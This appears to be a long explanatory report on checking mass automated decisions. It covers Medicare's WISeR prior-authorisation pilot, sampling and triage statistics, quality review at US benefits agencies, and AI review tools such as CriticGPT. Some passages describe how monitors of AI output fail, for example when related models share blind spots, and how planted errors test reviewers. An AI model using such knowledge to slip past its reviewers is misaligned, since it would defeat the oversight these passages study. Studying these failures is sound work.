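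Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* states that a board-certified, licensed physician reviews every denial. If so, physicians confirmed denials for over half of all requests in Washington and about 16% in Texas. The mix of procedures may differ, or Washington's doctors may have sent worse paperwork. Overuse is not an obvious explanation, since KFF's figures show that people in Washington used these services less than people in any other pilot state. Both states have the same signature requirement, but much probably depends on who reviews the requests and how strictly they read the rules.

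### A quarter of what Medicare does not spend

CMS pays each company a share of the money its denials save. For a denied request, CMS takes what Medicare typically spends on that service in that area, subtracts a percentage for claims it would have refused anyway, and pays the company 25% of the rest.

Suppose Medicare typically spends $17,200 on a nerve stimulator, the national average KFF found for 2024, and used to refuse 10% of such claims. If the denial stands, the company earns 25% of $15,480 (90% of $17,200), or $3,870. It earns nothing for an approval.

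CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* lists the agency's safeguards. CMS audits the companies' decisions, cuts payments to inaccurate companies and can expel them from the pilot. A company earns nothing for a denial that it reverses after a timely resubmission or that is overturned on appeal, and it bears the cost of handling every resubmission. These terms should discourage careless denials that a doctor can easily get overturned.

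But the pay cut is small. A company in the worst quality band still receives 90% of its payments, so in the example it would get $3,483 instead of $3,870. It would earn more overall if lower standards let it issue 12% more denials that weren't overturned. Expulsion is a much stronger threat, if the companies believe CMS would carry it out.

The safeguard for reversed denials also has a time limit. Under the payment rules, a resubmission can cancel the company's payment only if it arrives within 120 days of the first decision. After that, it counts as a new request. If a patient gives up for five months and then tries again successfully, the treatment has only been delayed, but the company can apparently keep its share of the supposed savings.

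Cigna's problem would have been visible in the time its doctors spent on reviews. A clinician in this pilot, however, could spend half an hour on a file and still lean towards refusing a borderline case because the employer prefers refusals. The records confirm the incentive but don't establish that any clinician acted on it. Removing the incentive would be easier than detecting its effects. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that Medicare's regional contractors already review claims and that CMS pays them for the cost of the work.

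CMS would answer that paying companies for the work itself gives them no reason to find waste. It also has some evidence that prior authorisation can be safe. The *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites an evaluation of an earlier Medicare programme that required prior authorisation for scheduled ambulance trips, which found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. But CMS describes paying companies a share of the savings as a "novel payment approach", so the evaluation supports prior authorisation more than it supports WISeR's payment method.

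### Letters that nobody sent

On 27 October, in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced a second release of more than 800 pages, which includes CMS's complaints to four of the six companies. Hanson's account of the letters suggests that many early problems had little to do with medical judgement.

| State and company | What CMS complained about, February and March 2026 |
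|---|---|
| New Jersey, Genzeon | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Arizona, Zyter | No decision letters had gone out to doctors or patients |
| Ohio, Innovaccer | The online portal had missed an extended deadline |
| Washington, Virtix | Some decision letters were blank or incomplete, and the pattern of denials raised questions |

Genzeon took responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter said its problems were technical, did not affect clinical review, and were over by the end of February.

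The payment scheme doesn't explain these backlogs well, because a company earns nothing from a request it hasn't answered. The clearest case is Ohio, where Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Even so, according to EFF's records, a medical provider there reported waiting more than a month and a half for a tracking number and cancelling operations in the meantime.

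Problems could also arise after approval. WSMA (2026), Washington's medical association, told CMS that some practices could not get paid despite valid approvals. CGS, the regional contractor for Ohio, warns in *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* that a claim may be refused for missing records if a doctor sends the right medical records under the wrong cover sheet. Even a conscientious physician at the technology company would not have seen those records.

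These delays matter to people in pain. In April, the Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals and found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to complete in about two weeks. One request elsewhere in the records went unanswered for 83 days. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drove two and a half hours for his usual spinal injection, learned on arrival that he needed approval, and had to make the trip again about a month later.

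A rushed launch may explain a lot of this, and the letters cover only the first three months. They don't show that patients permanently lost care they needed. To find out whether any did, somebody would have to follow individual patients.

### How few denials anyone contests

If the reviewer signs a wrong denial, the patient's remaining protection is to appeal. KFF found that private insurers in Medicare Advantage denied 3.2 million prior authorisation requests in 2023, or 6.4% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.7% of those denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those appealed.

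| Medicare Advantage, 2023 | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Requests denied | 3.2 million |
| Denials appealed | 374,000 |
| Denials reversed on appeal | 306,000 |
| Denials that nobody appealed | 2.8 million |

People choose which denials to appeal, so the 81.7% can't be used as an error rate for all denials. Federal investigators got a better estimate by re-examining denials themselves. In 2022 they reported that insurers should have granted 13% of the denied requests, according to Kiowa County Press' *Medicare's new AI experiment sparks alarm among doctors, lawmakers*. If that rate still held in 2023, insurers wrongly denied about 416,000 requests that year, more than the total number of appeals. Even if every appeal had contested a wrong denial, about 42,000 wrong denials would have gone unappealed. The true number is surely higher, because insurers upheld some of the denials that were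 appealed.

Contesting a denial in WISeR can be even harder. The easiest way to correct a mistake is for the doctor to resubmit the request, which is free. But a formal appeal requires a denied *claim*, so the doctor must first provide the treatment and bill Medicare, knowing that Medicare will refuse to pay. For a $17,200 stimulator, someone has to risk a lot of money to appeal. The rule that a company loses its payment when the patient wins on appeal therefore mainly protects people who can afford that risk.

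To contest a denial, a patient also needs to know the reason for it. A wound-care team told HMP Global Learning Network that Cohere had given an inaccurate reason for refusing treatment for a patient's foot. The team knew the patient's wounds well enough to spot the error. A patient who gets a blank letter, as some in Washington apparently did, can't check whether the reason for the denial is accurate.

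### Patients who never reach a denial

The first good evidence on WISeR's effects is a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. They used electronic health records to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country over the first six months. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, gives the raw changes:

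| Type of service | Pilot states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections in the spine | −7% | +14% |
| Other services in the pilot | −22% | −4% |
| Services planned for the pilot but never included | −2% | +5% |

Neprash and Barnett estimate a relative fall of about 15% for the injections and 20% for the other services. The raw figures imply 18% and 19%, so the published estimates presumably include some statistical adjustment. Use of the services that CMS planned to include but left out also fell by about 7% relative to other states, although that change was not statistically significant. Prior authorisation therefore probably caused most of the drop in the services it covered.

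This is a success for CMS if the procedures that weren't performed were wasteful, but we can't tell from the study whether they were. The effect also faded between the first quarter and the second. Doctors may have learned to write better requests, or part of the early drop may have been treatment that the chaotic launch only postponed.

The fall in use probably includes people who never received a denial. Some doctors will have stopped proposing the procedures because of the paperwork, and some patients will have tired of waiting. No clinician reviewed those cases, because there was no denial to sign. An audit of the companies' denials would miss these people, just as the disability backlog excludes claimants who never appeal.

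### WISeR's status in December 2026

Publishing the audit results would help show whether the clinicians' reviews are any good. In a letter to CMS that June, Representative DelBene's office (2026) complained that the agency had released no comprehensive data on the pilot.

Opponents in Congress have tried to end the WISeR pilot. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that the notice launching WISeR was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress. That opened a quicker route to repeal, but the Senate rejected repeal in July on a party-line vote, as Olsen (2026) reports in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*. A House committee had voted in June to cut off the pilot's funding, but that bill stalled.

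WISeR was still running at the start of December 2026 under a temporary spending law that expires on December 11. CMS plans to continue the pilot until the end of 2031 and may add more services and regions. According to EFF, an internal planning document from 2025 lists cancer treatment and air ambulances among the possible additions. A three-day wait for approval or a lost letter would be much more dangerous for those services than for a knee operation.

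## Can checking a sample, or only the doubtful cases, replace checking everything?

As worked out earlier, an institution with 100,000 decisions a day and 50 reviewers can properly check only 4,000 of them. Suppose it is a benefits agency whose software gets 2% of decisions wrong, or 2,000 a day. Its managers must choose which 4,000 to check. If they choose at random, they will learn how often the software is wrong. If they choose the decisions that look most doubtful, they will correct many more mistakes but learn much less about the 96,000 that nobody checked.

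### What a random sample can measure

When a random draw gives every decision the same chance, the share of wrong decisions in the sample is an estimate of the share in the whole. The number of cases needed is roughly

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected error rate, d is the acceptable margin on either side, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. With an error rate of 2% and a margin of half a percentage point, n comes to about 3,000. If experts re-examine that many decisions and find 60 wrong, the agency can be fairly confident that its true error rate lies between 1.5% and 2.5%.

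The formula for the sample size doesn't include the total number of decisions, so about 3,000 cases are enough for 100,000 decisions or 100 million. A small total requires somewhat fewer, about 2,300 for 10,000 decisions. Reviewing 3,000 cases at six minutes each takes 300 hours, less than the team has in one day. But halving the margin of error requires four times as many cases.

Rare faults are much harder to rule out. Suppose the experts find no errors in n cases. If the true error rate were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p is larger than about 3/n. So if they find no errors in 3,000 cases, they can be 95% confident that errors affect fewer than one decision in 1,000. To show that a fault is rarer than one in 100,000, the agency would need about 300,000 cases without an error, which would take all 50 reviewers 75 days to check. A fault that rare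 could still affect one person a day at this agency. If it could make someone lose their home, the managers would do better to test the software on cases designed to expose the fault.

All of this assumes the experts are right. If they noticed only 40% of the mistakes, they would find 24 instead of 60 and report an error rate of 0.8%, with a narrow margin of error that made the figure look reliable. Experts should therefore spend more time on sampled cases than on ordinary ones. Because of automation bias, they should also decide each case before seeing the software's answer.

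### Small groups disappear in the average

Suppose 1,000 of the day's 100,000 claimants are self-employed, and the software gets 20% of their claims, or 200, wrong because it misreads business accounts. It makes 1,800 errors on the other 99,000 claims, a rate of 1.8%.

A random sample of 3,000 will include about 30 self-employed people and perhaps six of their errors. Six out of 30 is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 8% to 39%. Reviewers would also have to think of looking at the group separately, because fixing all the group's errors would lower the overall rate only from 2% to 1.8%, a change well within the sample's half-point margin of error. For a group of 100 people with the same 20% error rate, more than half of all such samples would contain none of the group's errors.

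*Stratified sampling* deals with this by dividing the decisions into groups, called strata, and drawing a separate sample from each. The agency might check 250 self-employed claims and 2,750 others. With the same amount of work, it would find about 50 errors in each stratum and know the error rate for self-employed claims to within five percentage points.

It must then weight the results by each group's share of all cases. Without weighting, 100 errors in 3,000 cases gives an error rate of 3.3%, which is far too high because self-employed people's share of the sample is about eight times their share of all cases. Giving their 20% error rate a weight of 1% and everyone else's 1.8% rate a weight of 99% brings the estimate back to 2%.

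Agencies do get these details wrong. In 2005 GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed how the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears disputes over American veterans' benefits, sampled its own decisions. The Board had only recently begun including decisions from the end of the year. It still wasn't properly weighting original decisions against those on cases a court had sent back, although GAO expected that to make little difference.

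Stratifying also helps only with groups somebody has thought of. If nobody suspects that business accounts cause trouble, the agency won't have a stratum for them.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

In triage, the software gives each decision a confidence score. Decisions above the agency's threshold take effect automatically, and people review the rest. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, analyse the trade-off between *coverage*, the share of decisions the machine handles alone, and accuracy within that share. Raising the threshold should leave fewer errors among the automated decisions, but it lowers coverage and so sends more decisions to people.

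If the score ranked every wrong decision below every right one, our agency could automate 98% of its decisions without error and send the other 2,000 to reviewers, who would need only half the day to check them. In practice, some wrong decisions score higher than right ones. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the shortfall from this ideal to several causes, including inherently ambiguous cases, models too weak for the task, scores that rank cases badly, and conditions that have changed since training.

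They also found that recalibrating confidence scores, a popular remedy, does little. A score is *well calibrated* if decisions with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Engineers can often correct an overconfident score by rescaling it, so that 99% becomes 90%, for example. But rescaling usually leaves the files in the same order, so the 4,000 files with the lowest scores don't change.

Calibration still matters if the agency relies on the number itself, as this invented example shows. In it, reviewers correct every mistake they see.

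| How the agency chooses files | Files reviewed | Errors corrected | Errors left | Error rate among unreviewed decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4,000 | 80 | 1,920 | 2.0% |
| Least confident 4,000, score ranks well | 4,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 0.8% |
| Everything under 90% confidence, same ranking but overconfident score | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 1.5% |
| Least confident 4,000, score ranks badly | 4,000 | 60 | 1,940 | 2.0% |

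With a good ranking, the same staff are 15 times as productive as with random choice. In the third row, the score is so overconfident that only 1,000 files fall below the cut-off, though reviewers have time for 3,000 more. The agency can solve that by rescaling the score or by always reviewing the 4,000 files with the lowest confidence. Rescaling can't help in the last row, where the score assigns high confidence to the wrong cases and triage does slightly worse than random choice.

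The case in the last row is quite possible. A common way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask it the same question several times and count how many answers agree. But software that always compares this year's income with last year's tax record will make the same mistake every time, and so will get a very high confidence score.

The assumption of perfect reviewers is too generous, but triage may help real reviewers catch a larger share of errors. In the second row, 30% of the files they open contain an error instead of 2%, and the baggage-screening experiments found that people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are common. Doubtful files probably take longer to review, though. If each takes twelve minutes, the team can review only 2,000.

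### Learning to defer

A low confidence score means that the machine may be wrong, but a person won't necessarily do better. Suppose the software has a 70% chance of being right about one claim and a caseworker has a 72% chance. On a second claim, the software has an 85% chance and the caseworker 99%. A confidence threshold sends the first claim to the caseworker before the second, although her review raises the chance of a correct decision by two percentage points on the first and 14 on the second.

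*Learning to defer* is a family of methods that train a system to compare itself with a person on each case and pass on the cases the person is likely to handle better. The training data has to include people's decisions as well as the correct answers, so that the system can learn which cases those are. Early versions assumed that the person was always available and performed equally well all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) tracks how many cases the person has already handled, adjusts the person's expected performance to that workload, and sets upper and lower limits on the share of cases people receive.

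Which cases the system should send for review also depends on the length of the queue. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out the best rule when deferred cases have to wait for an expert. The system should defer a case if the expected cost of the machine's error is greater than the cost of the review plus the cost of the extra delay for everyone behind it. Suppose a wrong decision costs $100, and review and delay together cost $5 when the queue is short. The system should then defer any case with more than a 5% chance of error. If a longer queue raises the total to $15, the threshold rises to 15%.

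This rule makes sense for a busy office, but it means claimants with identical files get different treatment on a Monday and a Friday. The calculation also assumes that experts always give the correct answer, but the experiments on wrong advice show that people often don't, especially if they see the machine's answer first.

### Why triage still needs a random sample

When a system accepts the machine's decision without human review, nobody finds out whether the decision was right. Saketos and colleagues show that if the first few reviews at some confidence level happen to look good, the system may start to accept everything at that level. It then gets no more reviews there, so nothing corrects its overestimate of the machine's accuracy.

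The algorithm assumes that the machine is less accurate than the results so far suggest, and defers more cases to human reviewers until there is enough evidence that the machine is reliable at a given confidence level. This works in the model, where the machine's accuracy at each level never changes. In a real agency, the machine can become less accurate at a level already judged reliable because the rules change, a supplier updates the software, or a new kind of claimant applies.

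The simplest protection is to keep checking some of the confident decisions at random. Our agency could give 3,600 reviews a day to the most doubtful files and draw 400 at random from the remaining 96,400. If 15% of the 400 doubtful files that lose their review contained a mistake, about 56 more people a day would be left with a wrong decision, after allowing for the few errors that the random sample turns up.

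In return, the agency would have a random sample of 8,000 checked decisions after 20 working days. If about 0.9% of those decisions were wrong, it would know the error rate among unreviewed decisions to within 0.2 percentage points. It could then work out that triage was catching about 1,140 of 2,000 errors a day, or 57%. Without the sample, it would know how many errors triage caught but not how many it missed.

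### Planting known mistakes

Random samples can also measure how many errors reviewers catch, but slowly. When 2% of decisions are wrong, an agency has to re-examine 10,000 of them to find 200 errors and check how many the reviewers caught. Planting 200 decisions that the agency already knows to be wrong takes much less work. If reviewers correct 120 of these *seeded* cases, their catch rate is about 60%, give or take seven percentage points. Anthropic's experiment with the dangerous command was a test of this kind.

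Seeded cases can easily make reviewers look better than they are. The planted errors may be obvious, and reviewers may learn to recognise them. Adding 200 errors to a batch of 10,000 that already contains 200 also nearly doubles the error rate, which should itself make reviewers more alert.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a test for software security that divides a reviewer's miss rate on the machine's own flaws by the miss rate on independently planted flaws. A ratio of 1 means the machine's flaws are no harder to notice than the planted ones. If caseworkers miss 40% of planted errors and 60% of the software's real ones, the ratio is 1.5, and they catch 40% of the real errors rather than the 60% the planted errors would suggest. Ghanem expects high ratios when related AI models write and check the same work, because they tend to share blind spots. A person who reads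 the machine's verdict before forming a view also loses some independence.

To calculate the ratio, the agency needs some real errors, which it has to get from its random sample. It could then change the personal details in those errors and reuse them as the next batch of seeded cases. These would be as subtle as the software's actual mistakes, at least until somebody fixed the fault that caused them. The agency also needs a reliable way to stop a planted refusal from reaching a real claimant.

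### Social Security reviews half of its awards

The American disability programme has used triage for years to check decisions made by people rather than AI. By law, the Social Security Administration must check at least half of the awards made by state offices before those awards take effect. It draws its cases from the awards that a predictive model identifies as most likely to be wrong, according to its *Types of Federal Quality Reviews* (2026). The agency's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* gives the results for fiscal 2024.

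| Stage | Awards |
|---|---|
| Made by state offices | 691,173 |
| Reviewed | 354,496 |
| Returned for correction | 14,616 |
| Expected to become refusals | 5,707 |
| Expected to remain refusals after appeals | About 3,140 |

The agency estimates that these reviews and a few thousand others cost $74 million, including appeals, and will save $919 million over the claimants' lifetimes, or about $12 for every dollar spent. So triage can pay for itself. But the agency also expects appeals to overturn about 45% of the new refusals. Some of those claimants may have become sicker or found better evidence. Even so, the expected reversals are a reason not to count every change a reviewer makes as a correction.

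Targeting the doubtful cases seems worthwhile. GAO's *SSA Could Save Millions by Targeting Reviews of State Disability Decisions* (1990) found that SSA's reviews in 1988 had saved an estimated $69 million but corrected only about 10.5% of wrong awards. Concentrating on the most error-prone cases would have saved another $32 million. GAO warned that this would take more time and more medical staff, which is consistent with the suspicion that doubtful cases take longer to review.

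The law requires much less review of refusals. The agency uses a similar model to find doubtful ones, but these reviews are discretionary and have no required minimum. State offices must correct any faults the reviewers find, but those faults don't count against the offices' accuracy scores. Even a good triage system can be used mainly to find the mistakes that cost an agency money.

The targeted reviews also do not measure accuracy, since they concentrate on the awards most likely to be wrong. The agency measures accuracy through separate quality assurance reviews. In its annual report, it nevertheless says that reviewers found no deficiency in 98.3% of favourable decisions in the main insurance programme, but also that they returned 4.4% of that programme's awards as deficient. For the 98.3% figure, the agency apparently counted a case as deficient only if the outcome changed.

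### A 94% accuracy rate at the veterans' board

For nearly 15 years, the Board of Veterans' Appeals ran a quality review that turned out to be a very good experiment. It picked 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions at random and sent them to a team of full-time attorneys. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote a memo so that the judge could fix it before the decision went out.

Because the selection was random, reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike in every other way. If the attorneys were catching mistakes that mattered, veterans should have appealed the reviewed decisions less often, and the court should have overturned fewer of them. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) compared nearly 600,000 cases in *Quality review of mass adjudication* and found that review had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals.

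The Board told Congress that between 91% and 95% of its decisions were accurate. But SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from a Stanford research institute, reports that when the attorneys found no errors in a decision and the veteran appealed, the court sent it back nearly three quarters of the time. People appeal selectively, so this doesn't mean that three quarters of all decisions were wrong, but such a high rate is very hard to reconcile with careful checking.

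The problem was the attorneys' extremely forgiving definition of error, not the sampling. Five percent of roughly 50,000 decisions a year is 2,500 cases, enough to estimate a 94% accuracy rate to within about one point. Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because every error the attorneys recorded would have lowered the accuracy rate that the Board wanted to report. The Board decided 62% more cases in 2018 than in 2017 and still reported 94% accuracy, according to SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*.

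David Ames, who had run the review office, and Handan-Nader and colleagues argue in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that agencies can't fix this alone and need pressure from courts and the people affected, as well as better management. At a minimum, the person who defines and counts the errors should not have a budget that depends on the result. In November 2023, GAO's *Board of Veterans' Appeals Should Address Gaps in Its Quality Assurance Process* still found shortfalls in how the Board calculated its accuracy.

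### Monitoring AI after release

Agencies that use newer AI systems have less experience to draw on. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected problems from three workshops with more than 250 participants and from 87 papers. People who monitor these systems complained that they lacked trusted standards, struggled to hire qualified staff, and couldn't expand human checking as fast as their organisations rolled out AI.

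Organisations also often lack correct answers to compare the output with. The report notes that such answers may arrive late, cost a lot or never become available. Without them, an organisation can draw a random sample and still not know how many of the sampled decisions are wrong. A benefits agency is relatively well placed because it can pay an expert to decide the claim again.

Rao and colleagues list as open questions how to balance automated and human-checked monitoring, how often to monitor, and what should trigger a new evaluation. They don't recommend a sample size or a way to select the sample. The arithmetic above can supply the sample size once an organisation has decided which errors matter and how precisely it needs to know their rate. Many organisations don't seem to have made those decisions.

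### The people outside the sample

The main objection to all these methods is that they do nothing for people whose files nobody opened. Even with the good score and an error rate under 1%, 800 people a day at our agency get a wrong decision, which can mean losing housing benefit. The agency can know roughly how many there are without knowing who they are.

One reply is that reading every file wouldn't have saved her either, if it meant 14 seconds per file. Ames and colleagues make a version of this argument about American law since *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the 1970 Supreme Court case that gave welfare recipients a hearing before they lost their benefits. Individual rights like those in court were supposed to make decisions accurate, but they say agencies that decide huge numbers of cases have never achieved adequate accuracy this way. *The New Due Process* (Engstrom, Marcus and Setzer, 2027),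 a forthcoming article about civil courts, concludes that due process should also cover what institutions do to ensure accurate decisions at scale. On this view, a good sampling programme is part of what the agency owes the claimant.

Checking a sample can show how often a system fails, but it can only supplement each claimant's own right to be heard. In a recent arbitration case described by Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), decisions in three representative cases became precedent for all the remaining claimants, who had received no notice and taken no part. A court found the process unconscionable under California law, partly for that reason and partly because the claimants had no access to the other side's evidence and had weaker rights of appeal.

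Defenders of sampling can also point to individual appeals. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, building on a study of Social Security cases, argues that courts can use appeals to spot entrenched problems and press agencies to fix them for everyone. A sample can reveal such problems too, and the agency may then be able to reopen a whole group of cases. But most people never appeal, as Michigan's fraud findings and Medicare's denials showed, and a fault too rare to appear in the sample may also be too rare for a court to notice.

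In Europe, the agency would need one of the GDPR's exceptions for its unreviewed decisions, and would normally have to provide a human reviewer to anyone who asked. The same reviewers would have to handle these requests and the triaged files. If 30,000 of each day's unreviewed decisions were refusals and people contested 12% of them, roughly the rate in Medicare Advantage, the agency would receive 3,600 requests a day. At six minutes each, reviewers would have time for 400 other reviews, split between the doubtful files and the random sample.

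## Can AI help reviewers check more cases?

Software that made each review quicker would let the agency with 100,000 decisions a day and 50 reviewers check more of them. If a tool cut a proper check from six minutes to four, the same reviewers could check 6,000 decisions a day instead of 4,000, or 6% of the total instead of 4%. To check all 100,000, they would still have only 14.4 seconds for each, and would mostly be accepting whatever the tool had concluded.

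So it matters how much of the judgement the tool takes over. For the housing-benefit refusal, help could take any of these forms:

| Form of help | What the caseworker sees | What she still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding evidence | The payslip and the tax record side by side | Judge whether the refusal is right |
| Flagging faults | A warning that the tax record is a year old | Check the warning and look for other faults |
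| Criticising the draft | A paragraph on why the refusal is wrong | Decide whether the criticism is sound |
| Arguing both sides | A case for refusing and a case against | Decide which is stronger |
| Giving a verdict | "Refusal incorrect, 85% confident" | Accept or reject it |

Help from the bottom of the table could save the most time, but it also gives automation bias the most room.

### Showing the evidence and withholding the answer

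Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared several of these forms in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They asked paid online raters whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's chatbot Gemini was accurate. An AI rater with a search engine judged the same sentences and was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of the human raters.

The researchers began with triage. They kept the AI's answer unless its confidence was 62% or lower, in which case they used the raters' answer. This sent 280 sentences, about 15%, to people. On those sentences the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%, so the combination reached 89.3% accuracy overall.

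Separate groups of raters then got different kinds of help with the doubtful sentences.

| What the raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Arguments for both answers | No significant change | No significant change |

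Showing raters the AI's evidence without its verdict was the only form of assistance that helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Even when its verdict was wrong, the AI had often found useful web pages, and raters could draw their own conclusions from them.

With this kind of help, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. The AI alone misjudged about 236 sentences, while the AI and people together misjudged about 167, although people looked at only 15% of the sentences. Practice probably explains some of the gain, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round with more practised raters, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made their judgments significantly worse. An agency that buys a tool after a successful trial with new staff should therefore repeat the trial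 a year later.

### Social Security's Insight software

Most of the experiments on AI help used online raters, programmers or doctors. The best-documented tool for benefits decisions is Insight, which the US Social Security Administration uses to check the written decisions of its disability judges.

Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, describe how the agency built it. An employee who worked on cases pitched the idea. The appeals office had recruited lawyers with backgrounds in fields such as statistics and computer science, and had already turned the disability rules into a decision tree covering about 2,000 types of decision. Insight works in three steps:

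1. It extracts the findings and reasons from the text of a decision. The agency's templates put these in a fixed order, which makes them easier to find.
2. It adds facts from the agency's records, such as the claimant's date of birth.
3. It uses fixed rules and machine-learning models to look for about 30 kinds of fault. Staff had labelled past decisions to train the models.

Insight flags, for example, a decision that relies on an age-related rule that doesn't apply to the claimant. Other flags concern the claimant's "residual functional capacity", the most a person can still do at work despite an illness or injury. Insight links each flag to the relevant policy, but doesn't recommend a remedy or indicate who should win.

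Insight checks mainly for breaches of policy and contradictions within the decision, so a draft could pass every check and still rely on a misread X-ray. Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that such tools would need the same information as people to match human accuracy and breadth.

The best evidence on Insight's effects is in the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019). This audit reports an internal study of about 50,000 cases in the appeals office, where analysts review judges' decisions and recommend what to do with them.

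| | Analysts using Insight | Analysts not using it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors recorded per case | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Cases sent back to the analyst for quality problems | 12.6% | 21.5% |

Users also finished their cases 4.7 days sooner on average. But analysts chose whether to use Insight, so more careful analysts may have been more likely to use it, or analysts may have used it on the cases that suited it. A second internal study checked two of the flags and found each was right more than 86% of the time. That accuracy rate doesn't measure how many faults Insight misses. One user reported finding several legal errors in a decision where Insight had flagged none.

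Much less is known about the hearing offices, where staff run Insight on a draft before the judge issues it. The agency tracked so little there that the auditors couldn't tell whether drafts had improved or whether the appeals office was sending fewer cases back. The agency also required Insight only for fully favourable decisions, so drafts denying a claim were less certain to get the extra check.

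Insight also didn't seem to save the hearing offices much time. In the auditors' survey, 7 of 70 users in the hearing offices said it made them faster and 16 said slower. In the appeals office, 75 of 204 said faster and 15 said slower. One user said most of the feedback came after the draft was finished, so acting on it meant rewriting. Rewriting may be worth the time if it spares the claimant an appeal, but it doesn't help the office check more cases.

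Three years after the audit, Glaze and colleagues still described formal evaluation of Insight's effect on accuracy as limited. The agency has since received nearly $2 million for AI tools that will, among other things, flag problems in the reasoning of decisions. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* lists expected benefits but no results.

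### Software that criticises a draft

Insight can only find kinds of fault that somebody has thought of. A *critic* is a language model that reads a piece of work and describes any apparent faults. OpenAI built an influential early one, CriticGPT, to help people judge code written by ChatGPT.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to critique code. OpenAI paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The same programmers then rated several critiques of the code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it. OpenAI used these ratings to train the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback.

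CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors took around 50 minutes over a typical review. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. Their main contribution was to remove false alarms, since CriticGPT often complained about trifles or described bugs that didn't exist. They added points of their own less often. (OpenAI also reported that raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. The paper's abstract compares them with human critiques, and OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* compares them with ChatGPT's.)

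McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one person had already rated "flawless". When it objected to an answer, a second person who read the critique found a problem that substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of answers rated flawless. The comparison slightly overstates CriticGPT's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers it had objected to. About three quarters of its objections did not lead to a substantially lower rating.

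### AI code reviewers since 2025

CriticGPT mostly read short pieces of code. Today's AI reviewers work on whole projects and at a much larger scale. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites GitHub's figure of 60 million reviews by Copilot alone. OpenAI's Trębacz (2025) reported in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that the company's AI reviewer covers every internal pull request and that more than 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive. Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, according to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025).

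ZenML adds that OpenAI favoured precision (the share of comments that are right) over recall (the share of faults found), because developers stop reading a tool that keeps raising false alarms. This is a sensible choice, but it makes a lack of comments weaker evidence that code is sound. Suppose a change to a program contains 100 faults and the tool makes 40 comments, of which 36 are right. Its precision is 90%, but it has missed 64 faults. Developers would have good reason to be pleased with the tool, but they would be wrong to treat code without comments as safe.

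Recall is hard to measure because somebody has to know all the faults. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* notes that evaluations increasingly compare an AI's comments with human reviewers' comments. This shows how much of the human review the AI can reproduce, but gives it no credit for finding faults that people missed. In addition, about three quarters of human comments concern matters such as naming and readability, not whether the program works.

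The share of comments that developers act on is easier to measure, but it varies widely. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a deployment at the appliance maker Beko in which 73.8% of automated comments were marked as resolved. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites earlier research in which 60–70% stayed unresolved. Neither figure measures precision, since a developer can close a comment without fixing anything or ignore a correct one.

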